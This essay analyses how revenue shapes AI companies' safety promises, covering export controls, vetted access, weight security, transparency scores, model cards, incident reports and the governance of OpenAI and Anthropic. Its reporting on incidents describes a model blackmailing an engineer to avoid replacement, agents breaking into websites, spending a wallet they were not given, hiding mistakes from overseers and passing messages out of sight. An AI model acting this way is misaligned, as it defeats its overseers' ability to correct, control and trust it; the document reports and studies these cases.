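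Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. It was responding to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

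Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had brought government controls on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. If the warnings were marketing, they were reckless, because they helped persuade officials to shut down the company's best product for nearly three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

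Anthropic has since turned the temporary restriction into a permanent division between customers. In September it kept the split for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and cut Fable's typical cost by about a quarter, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that companies may now have to answer customers' complaints as well as offer a smarter model. In October Anthropic expanded its vetting of security professionals into three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

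This arrangement is far easier to sustain than withholding a model. Anthropic can sell the same model to almost everyone and loses only the requests it blocks and the customers who leave because of the blocks. Vetted customers also get something that a rival may not offer.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI did this from the start. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it also sold to ordinary customers. Its systems could send requests flagged as suspicious to a less capable model, but people who verified their identity could do legitimate security work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits. In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often, and said it was extending the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

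Anthropic chose a small number of large organizations, which are easier to supervise, but this left out the lone researcher who maintains an important program. OpenAI let in far more people, at a greater risk that one of them would misuse the model or lose their password. OpenAI also gave up less revenue, because it never kept its main model from the public. It had more computing capacity than Anthropic, so it had less need to turn customers away.

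OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. According to Sobhan, the company limited the model to vetted partners and postponed the full launch, and Sam Altman complained that the process wasn't "optimal". Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. A company that delays under such pressure may be protecting its future sales, because refusing could lead to a shutdown like the one Anthropic suffered.

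### Models that anyone can keep

A developer that releases a model's weights can neither bill nor monitor people who run the model on their own machines. Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in early 2023. It had offered the model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

In his July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness would keep Meta from depending on a rival's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Meta's own products would also benefit if outside developers improved Llama and built tools for it. He also argued that openness was safer, because many people could inspect the models and hostile states would probably steal closed ones anyway. Openness didn't threaten Meta's advertising business, and Llama's popularity lowered the price of AI models,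 which Meta had to use but didn't sell.

Meta began to qualify its open-source policy in July 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers and it started an expensive campaign to hire researchers. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In December, Bloomberg reported that the company was developing a model, code-named Avocado, that it might keep closed and sell access to. In January 2026, Meta said it would test paid subscriptions to its apps with extra AI features. In April, it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, offered some partners early access to an API, and said it hoped to open later versions.

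Stratechery thought Meta's move away from openness was a mistake even commercially, because Meta has no cloud business to protect and a good free model would lower the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. On that view, advertising revenue still favored openness, so it can't explain the change by itself. The prospect of a new source of income can explain it, since Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely for AI, and a company spending that much has a strong reason to charge for the result.

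Safety is a less convincing explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. Stratechery judged it competitive but not state of the art, and Chinese companies were already giving away capable models. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta might stop opening its models if their abilities changed in a dangerous way, so he may well have meant the warning. But the caution came at about the same time as plans to sell the product.

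OpenAI moved slightly in the other direction in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed them for extra safety tests. Because filters on OpenAI's servers couldn't protect a model that ran elsewhere, the company's researchers imitated an attacker by training the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. The model still didn't reach the level that OpenAI's framework treats as high risk.

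OpenAI gave up little revenue with the release, because two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private. The free models also gave developers an alternative to Chinese ones, and may have attracted organizations that couldn't send their data to OpenAI. Similarly, Google gives away its smaller Gemma models while it sells Gemini, and xAI has published old versions of Grok after replacing them. All three companies hold back the models customers are most willing to pay for, which are usually the most capable and so the most dangerous to lose control of.

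### Guarding the weights

Keeping a model closed works only if nobody steals it. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", with particular attention to hackers and disloyal staff. They also agreed to limit access to employees who needed it for their jobs and to protect the weights as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets. This promise probably fits the revenue model as well as any safety promise does. A thief who took Claude's weights could misuse them without Anthropic's filters, and could also sell the product Anthropic had spent billions to make.

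The safety and commercial interests diverge as the thief becomes more capable. In 2024 RAND, the research institute that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its pause promise, published a scale of five security levels. The last column below is a judgment about business incentives and does not come from RAND.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources | Would protecting sales justify it? |
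|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Yes |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Mostly, though checks on staff slow research |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million | Only in part |
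| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion | Probably not |

The commercial incentive to prevent theft of a model weakens as security improves. To use invented numbers, suppose a theft would cost the model's owner $2 billion in sales. Good ordinary security that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent would be worth $160 million a year. Cutting the chance further, to half a percent, would be worth only another $30 million a year, but could cost hundreds of millions in special buildings, isolated networks and lost research time. The company's loss could be smaller still if an intelligence service stole the model for its own hacking, because it might never sell the model to anybody, but the harm to everyone else could be enormous.

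The law also helps protect property. A company can sue a competitor that uses its secrets, and prosecutors can charge the person who took them. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and software to benefit Chinese firms. Such penalties deter rivals and ambitious employees but do very little to deter a foreign government.

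Anthropic's May 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard is close to where its commercial and safety interests diverge. It defined these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, which may include many of the technical staff at an AI company. Anthropic had a commercial reason to guard against dishonest employees, the kind of thief the White House text mentions. But doing so thoroughly would mean restricting the researchers who build its products, and it may have judged the delay worse than the risk.

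Selling Claude through more channels has made its weights harder to protect from theft. Anthropic offers the model through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own API, so the weights run in data centers that other companies operate. Each new channel brings in customers but also gives thieves more people and machines to target.

Anthropic has since put more staff and research into security, but it no longer promises to achieve some measures alone, including protection against the most capable states. RAND thought the highest level of security would probably require help from national security agencies, which have a reason to pay for it that Anthropic's customers lack.

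## What do companies keep publishing about their models?

A company that guards its model's weights can still publish a lot about the model, and some of that information wins customers. A high score on a programming test gives a software firm a reason to switch suppliers. An outside security audit helps the firm's lawyers approve the purchase, so OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports, which assess how a company protects its customers' data. A safety score that beats a competitor's can also go into a sales presentation.

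Other information mainly helps rivals and plaintiffs. A competitor could learn from the size of a model and the computing power used to train it, and an author could search a list of training data for her own books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies, so publishing such a list could be very expensive. In the earlier formula, L stands for the legal losses a company avoids by keeping a promise. A promise to disclose training data can make L negative, because keeping it exposes the company to lawsuits.

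A company that cared only about revenue would therefore keep publishing test scores, certificates and terms of use, and would reveal less and less about training data, computing power and its failures. It is harder to predict whether it would publish results from tests for dangerous abilities. Those results may reassure a careful buyer, but after an accident a plaintiff could quote them to show that the company knew about the danger.

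In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and data, citing both competition and safety. Three years earlier, it had published the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

### Three years of transparency scores

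Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as how much energy they used in training. Ten developers averaged 37 points in the original *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and fourteen averaged 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Thirteen averaged just under 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

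The three averages are not directly comparable. In 2023 the researchers searched for published information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to write reports, and much of the rise came from information that developers first disclosed in those reports. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new questions and left only nine of the old ones unchanged. They also made several questions stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, so part of the fall reflects a harder test.

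Some of the fall in disclosure is real, though. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its training computers, but in 2025 it named no supplier. Meta disclosed how many chips it used for an earlier Llama model. For Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total chip hours, and it published no technical report. The share of developers who agreed to write a report for the researchers fell from 74 percent to 30 percent.

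The 2025 answers divide much as the revenue explanation predicts:

| Information | Who can use it | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Customers and the company's own lawyers | 13 |
| Results of ability tests | Customers and investors | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | Customers, but also thieves | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Careful buyers, regulators and plaintiffs | 4 |
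| Evidence that safeguards work | Careful buyers, regulators and plaintiffs | 3 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | Rivals | 2 |
| Sources of licensed training data | Rivals and plaintiffs | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Anyone checking the test scores | 0 |

The last row matters to buyers because a model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test measures. Twelve companies published scores for their models' abilities, but none published how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, and only two released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

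The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so needs to know more about it. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy enough for enterprises.

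I would not put much weight on four companies, however. IBM spent only about $10 million on the model it described, so it had far less to hide from competitors than a company at the frontier. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39. One developer declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency didn't suit a company focused on enterprises.

Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain by its revenue. It already earned most of its money from businesses, yet it scored at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and other resources behind its model. It answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. OpenAI earned most of its money from consumers at the time, but the two companies got the same result on 85 questions. Their competition to build the best model seems to have mattered more than who paid for it.

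Meta's record also fits the revenue explanation poorly. Its score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, while it continued to earn nearly all its revenue from advertising and release its model weights for free. The drop more likely came from lawsuits from authors over its training data and its effort to catch up with OpenAI and Google than from any change in revenue. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to each company's choice, since IBM answered every question about the resources behind its model and Mistral answered none.

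### Does a low mark mean inaction?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no items. It scores sixteen companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, a practice that, according to the paper, the market clearly encouraged.

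The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta, scored zero. Companies have commercial reasons to guard weights, but the White House text didn't require them to describe their security in public, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the sixteen also develop few models of their own. When the transparency researchers asked about security the following year, eight of thirteen companies disclosed enough to earn the point. Many of the companies that scored zero earlier therefore probably hadn't published their security measures, though some may really have done little.

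A good mark can mislead as well. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations. The following August, Reuters exposed the company's rules on romantic chats with children.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, uses expert judgment instead of yes-or-no questions. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The table shows only the grades for sharing information, from this index and the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

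| Company | Transparency index, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Information sharing, December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 80% | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 83% | B | B- |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 77% | C | B- |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 67% | D- | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 | Did not sign | C | D |

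OpenAI came first in one assessment and well below Anthropic in another because the graders asked about different things. A company can publish a long account of its safety tests, which the White House commitments covered, while revealing nothing about its training data. The experts stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so their July grades don't cover that summer's rogue agents or how the companies reported them.

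### Late and missing model cards

A system card or model card is most useful on the day a company releases a model, when customers are deciding whether to use it. Delaying the release to finish the card also costs the company the most money at that point.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It said that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. Google began charging developers for the model on April 4 but didn't publish the card until three weeks after the release. In August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

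OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. A spokesperson said the model wouldn't get a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model. That was a reasonable reading of the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. But OpenAI at first sold GPT-4.1 only through its API, to the developers and businesses who should have had the most use for a card. In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, it launched a web page with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

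Google's disputed Deep Think update of February 2026 may be a similar case. If it was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Gallagher suspects, customers spent about a week using a model with no card of its own.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, but the draft applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months and took six, without publicly explaining the delay. It also released Grok 4 on July 9 with no model card. An adviser said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the company didn't publish a card until August 20. In the meantime, xAI won its Pentagon contract.

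None of the companies seems to have lost a major customer over these delays. Google could still charge for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI could still sell GPT-4.1, and xAI could still win a government contract. Buyers may value a card once it exists, but these cases suggest they won't delay a purchase to get one. So P, the revenue that prompt publication protects, is small.

### Why publish embarrassing results?

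Some system cards have become longer and more awkward, which suggests that revenue isn't the whole explanation for publishing them. If it were, they should have turned into advertisements. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 in March 2024 was about 40 pages long. Its card for Claude 4 in May 2025 was 120 pages long, and far more of it concerned how the model might misbehave.

In one test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails implied that its replacement would share its values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself.

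The blackmail result made headlines around the world but apparently did little harm to sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $3 billion at the end of May to more than $5 billion in August. A bank that wants help with its software has little reason to worry about such a contrived situation. Anthropic also ran a similar test on rival models and reported in June that Gemini 2.5 Flash had resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. The comparison made blackmail look like an industry-wide problem that Anthropic had taken the initiative to test for.

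Candor about strange behavior can therefore do little harm to a company's business, and may even help a company that sells itself on safety. Such candor can still be sincere. Because Anthropic published the blackmail result, researchers elsewhere could study it and try to reproduce it. But a company gives up more when it publishes a result that makes customers hesitate, such as a high rate of successful attacks on its agents.

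Anthropic's risk reports also help the company justify its next release by explaining why the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic relied on one in August 2026 when it argued against a pause. Outsiders can at least examine and attack the reasoning, which a short assurance wouldn't allow. Publication is also no longer wholly voluntary, because California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new frontier models since January 2026.

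### OpenAI's incident reports

Reports of rogue agents are less flattering to an AI company than its other reports, because an agent that breaks into a website during the company's own tests makes the company look careless. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish accounts of criminals and propagandists they have caught using their models, but in those cases someone else did wrong and the company's security team looks good for catching them.

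OpenAI could hardly have hidden the July break-in at Hugging Face from the company itself. It published its findings on August 26, alongside reports from two independent research firms. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some facts were still missing. Anthropic also disclosed similar incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes and overly hard or impossible tasks that had pushed the agents to cheat. Those explanations may be accurate, but they are also the kind that customers forgive most easily.

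OpenAI said nothing about another incident until outsiders found it. Since mid-May, its agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and used it as a message board. Researchers documented the activity, and Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's reply that the episode was similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

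Within about two weeks, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six new cases. It admitted that its earlier reporting had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for reporting such problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

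By October 16 the total had reached 19 incidents. In one case, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it and spent some of the money. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI reported them months later. The delay was not always concealment, since OpenAI didn't learn of three of the four latest cases until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

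Disclosing an incident can cost a company less than staying silent if the incident might come out anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident costs a company $50 million in sales, but that it would lose $300 million if a journalist revealed the incident first. Silence is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. After outsiders had found the wiki and employees had talked to reporters, OpenAI had good reason to think the chance was higher than that.

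If fear of exposure explained OpenAI's reports, they would mainly cover incidents that left traces outside the company. Some of the reported incidents did, such as agents uploading files to public websites, but at least three of the first six happened where outsiders were unlikely to see them. While training a version of Astra, OpenAI found 27 cases of the model leaving notes that told its future self to feel no "obligation to be subservient". Another model wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes from the people overseeing it, and a group of agents exchanged messages through an internal software store. An employee could have leaked any of these, but the risk of exposure did not clearly require OpenAI to report them.

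OpenAI also disclosed more damaging detail about the hospital case than it needed to. It said its automated grader hadn't consistently marked the model's behavior as a problem. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had argued in September that such graders probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made further cheating more likely. The disclosure gave critics evidence that OpenAI's own methods were partly at fault. OpenAI added that it had since improved its grading and cut off live internet access during training and testing.

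I doubt that these reports win many buyers. Few customers can tell whether 19 incidents is a lot, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many it left out. The framework is voluntary, and the company decides which cases to include. The law doesn't explain the reports well either, since California requires companies to report only a narrow class of serious incidents, and those reports go to the state. Pressure from employees, researchers and the press explains them better, along with some conviction among the staff who investigate these cases. One of those staff, Marcus Williams, said publicly that OpenAI wanted to be more open about the misalignment it saw.

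Independent records only partly make up for what companies leave out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores cases by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and how it tried to avoid detection, and lists 25 that involved both. But METR can include only incidents that somebody has noticed and reported, so a company that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that never searches.

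OpenAI has asked other developers, researchers and regulators to help create a common reporting standard. The standard would make its reports more useful by letting readers compare companies. It would also suit OpenAI commercially, since its competitors would have to publish their embarrassing cases too.

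## Can ownership, law or conviction protect a promise that costs money?

OpenAI published embarrassing incident reports that neither its customers nor the law required, so revenue can't be the only influence on how these companies behave. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tried to counter that influence through their ownership structures, by giving people with no claim on the profits some power over those with a claim.

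### OpenAI and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case where OpenAI became extremely profitable, and it would have no effect otherwise.

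The nonprofit's board also controlled the subsidiary, and in November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

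An independent review concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a nonprofit could stop a dangerous project. But the directors had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and they still couldn't uphold the decision against opposition from staff and investors.

Investors then pressed OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which could be cut to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Customers had no reason to care about the cap, so the pressure came only from investors. OpenAI had also proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give up control, but it dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware,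 who supervise charities in their states.

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, holds 26 percent of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. Investors got the cap removed, but state attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control. The foundation now benefits from moderate success as well as enormous success, but it gave up its claim to all returns above the cap.

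An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Still, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in to stop a release that is already going ahead.

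### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, all together |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
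| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's original safeguard was its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's special shares let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's arrangements insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors.

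The founders' share is newer. It came with the listing and lets them choose who fills the other three seats. Lichtenberg (2026) found in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could keep this power even after giving away 98 percent of their shares. The power lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders on these seats, as Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus.

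On paper the trust still has a majority of the board, but in October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for another of the four seats and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. If employees sided with management, the trust would have chosen three of the seven directors.

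The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralize the trust's powers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. Unanimity would be hard to get, since any one founder could save the trust by siding with it. But the trustees know the founders have this option, and that may make them less willing to start a fight.

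They probably wouldn't start many. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it can only choose directors and give advice. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending decisions about a dangerous model to the board. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

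A controlling founder can keep a costly promise, but only if he wants to. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Other shareholders could not have forced either company to loosen its limits on military use, but both did.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

In July 2026, a Delaware court held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of an ordinary corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance stockholders' wealth against other people's interests. *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (Gadinis, 2026) cites the case to show how much freedom Anthropic's board has. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis gives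 the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors could turn down such an offer.

That allows directors to keep a costly promise but hardly obliges them to, and a shareholder who sued over the lost profits would probably lose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring that claim. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so plenty of investors qualify. Even they would struggle to win, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

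Critics of such arrangements worry instead that the guardians have too much freedom. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept an independent board after Unilever bought it, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in a dispute over that board's politics. The legal scholar Jesse Fried complained to Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. His objection is fair from an investor's point of view, but a safety promise needs a guardian that will uphold it even when the owner loses money. Anthropic's trustees also have much less freedom than the Ben & Jerry's board did.

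### Investors without votes

Shareholders who can't vote can still sell their shares. Tallarita argues that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Employees may press it too. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, an average of about $44 million each. If a six-month pause cut the share price by 10 percent, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. The founders hold over $20 billion each, though they have pledged to give away 80 percent. The vote on the trust's disputed director would fall to employees, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the money to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

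Suppliers have leverage over Anthropic through their contracts. Two of them, Amazon and Google, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares carry no votes, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. The chip maker AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and has paid half. A long pause that left Anthropic with no use for new chips could delay the rest. Zinner stresses that nobody has shown a supplier using such rights to pressure the company.

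Dario Amodei responded to doubters on the day of the listing by promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added. He also argued that the listing put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. Anthropic's finances support his argument, at least for a while. According to Zinner, the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. That is enough to cover the financial commitments due within a year, but not the far larger ones due later.

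### What a prospectus adds

When Google went public in 2004, it put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its prospectus. The motto was too vague for anyone to enforce. But under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates a specific, important fact or misleads them by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages generally cover the share price's fall below the offer price. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 in its public offering, so a fall to $73 caused by a false statement could cost it up to about $11 billion.

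This makes the prospectus a better source than a blog post, and it also shaped what Anthropic chose to admit. Gadinis notes that Anthropic warned that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation whichever side wins. It told investors that directors must weigh the public benefit against investors' returns, so it will already have warned anyone who later sues because a delayed model cost money.

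The founders' letter makes the bolder claim that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The shortage of servers that spring makes it debatable whether the lost revenue was "substantial". But investors would hardly sell their shares on learning that Anthropic had sacrificed less than it claimed, so the exaggeration carries little legal risk. Because securities law protects investors' money, it would punish Anthropic for hiding a security failure that later drove away banks, but not for breaking a promise if doing so made the shares go up.

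SpaceX, which owns xAI, has promised less. Gadinis reports that the company's June prospectus described Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users more flexibility and control.

### Laws that make a breach expensive

A law can help a costly promise survive in two ways. It can use fines and lawsuits to raise L, the losses a company avoids by keeping its word. It can also lower F, the revenue the company forgoes, by making rivals do the same thing. The invented company described earlier would lose $1.2 billion by delaying a model for three months, and would avoid $200 million in expected accident losses. It would lose that much because customers would go to competitors. If a law made the competitors wait too, the delay might cost only $50 million a month, or $150 million in total, which is less than the $200 million it would save.

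| Measure | In effect | Main demands on the largest developers | Effect on the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Small fines; a better chance that a breach comes out |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Small fines; faster discovery |
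| Illinois's SB 315 | 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual audits by outsiders | A much better chance of discovery |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; fines possible under the AI Act from August 2026 | Assess severe risks; proceed only if they are acceptable | Potentially large fines |

Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which makes the framework close to a legal duty. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in under eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. The loss of trust after an official finding might cost far more, so the law probably works mainly through publicity.

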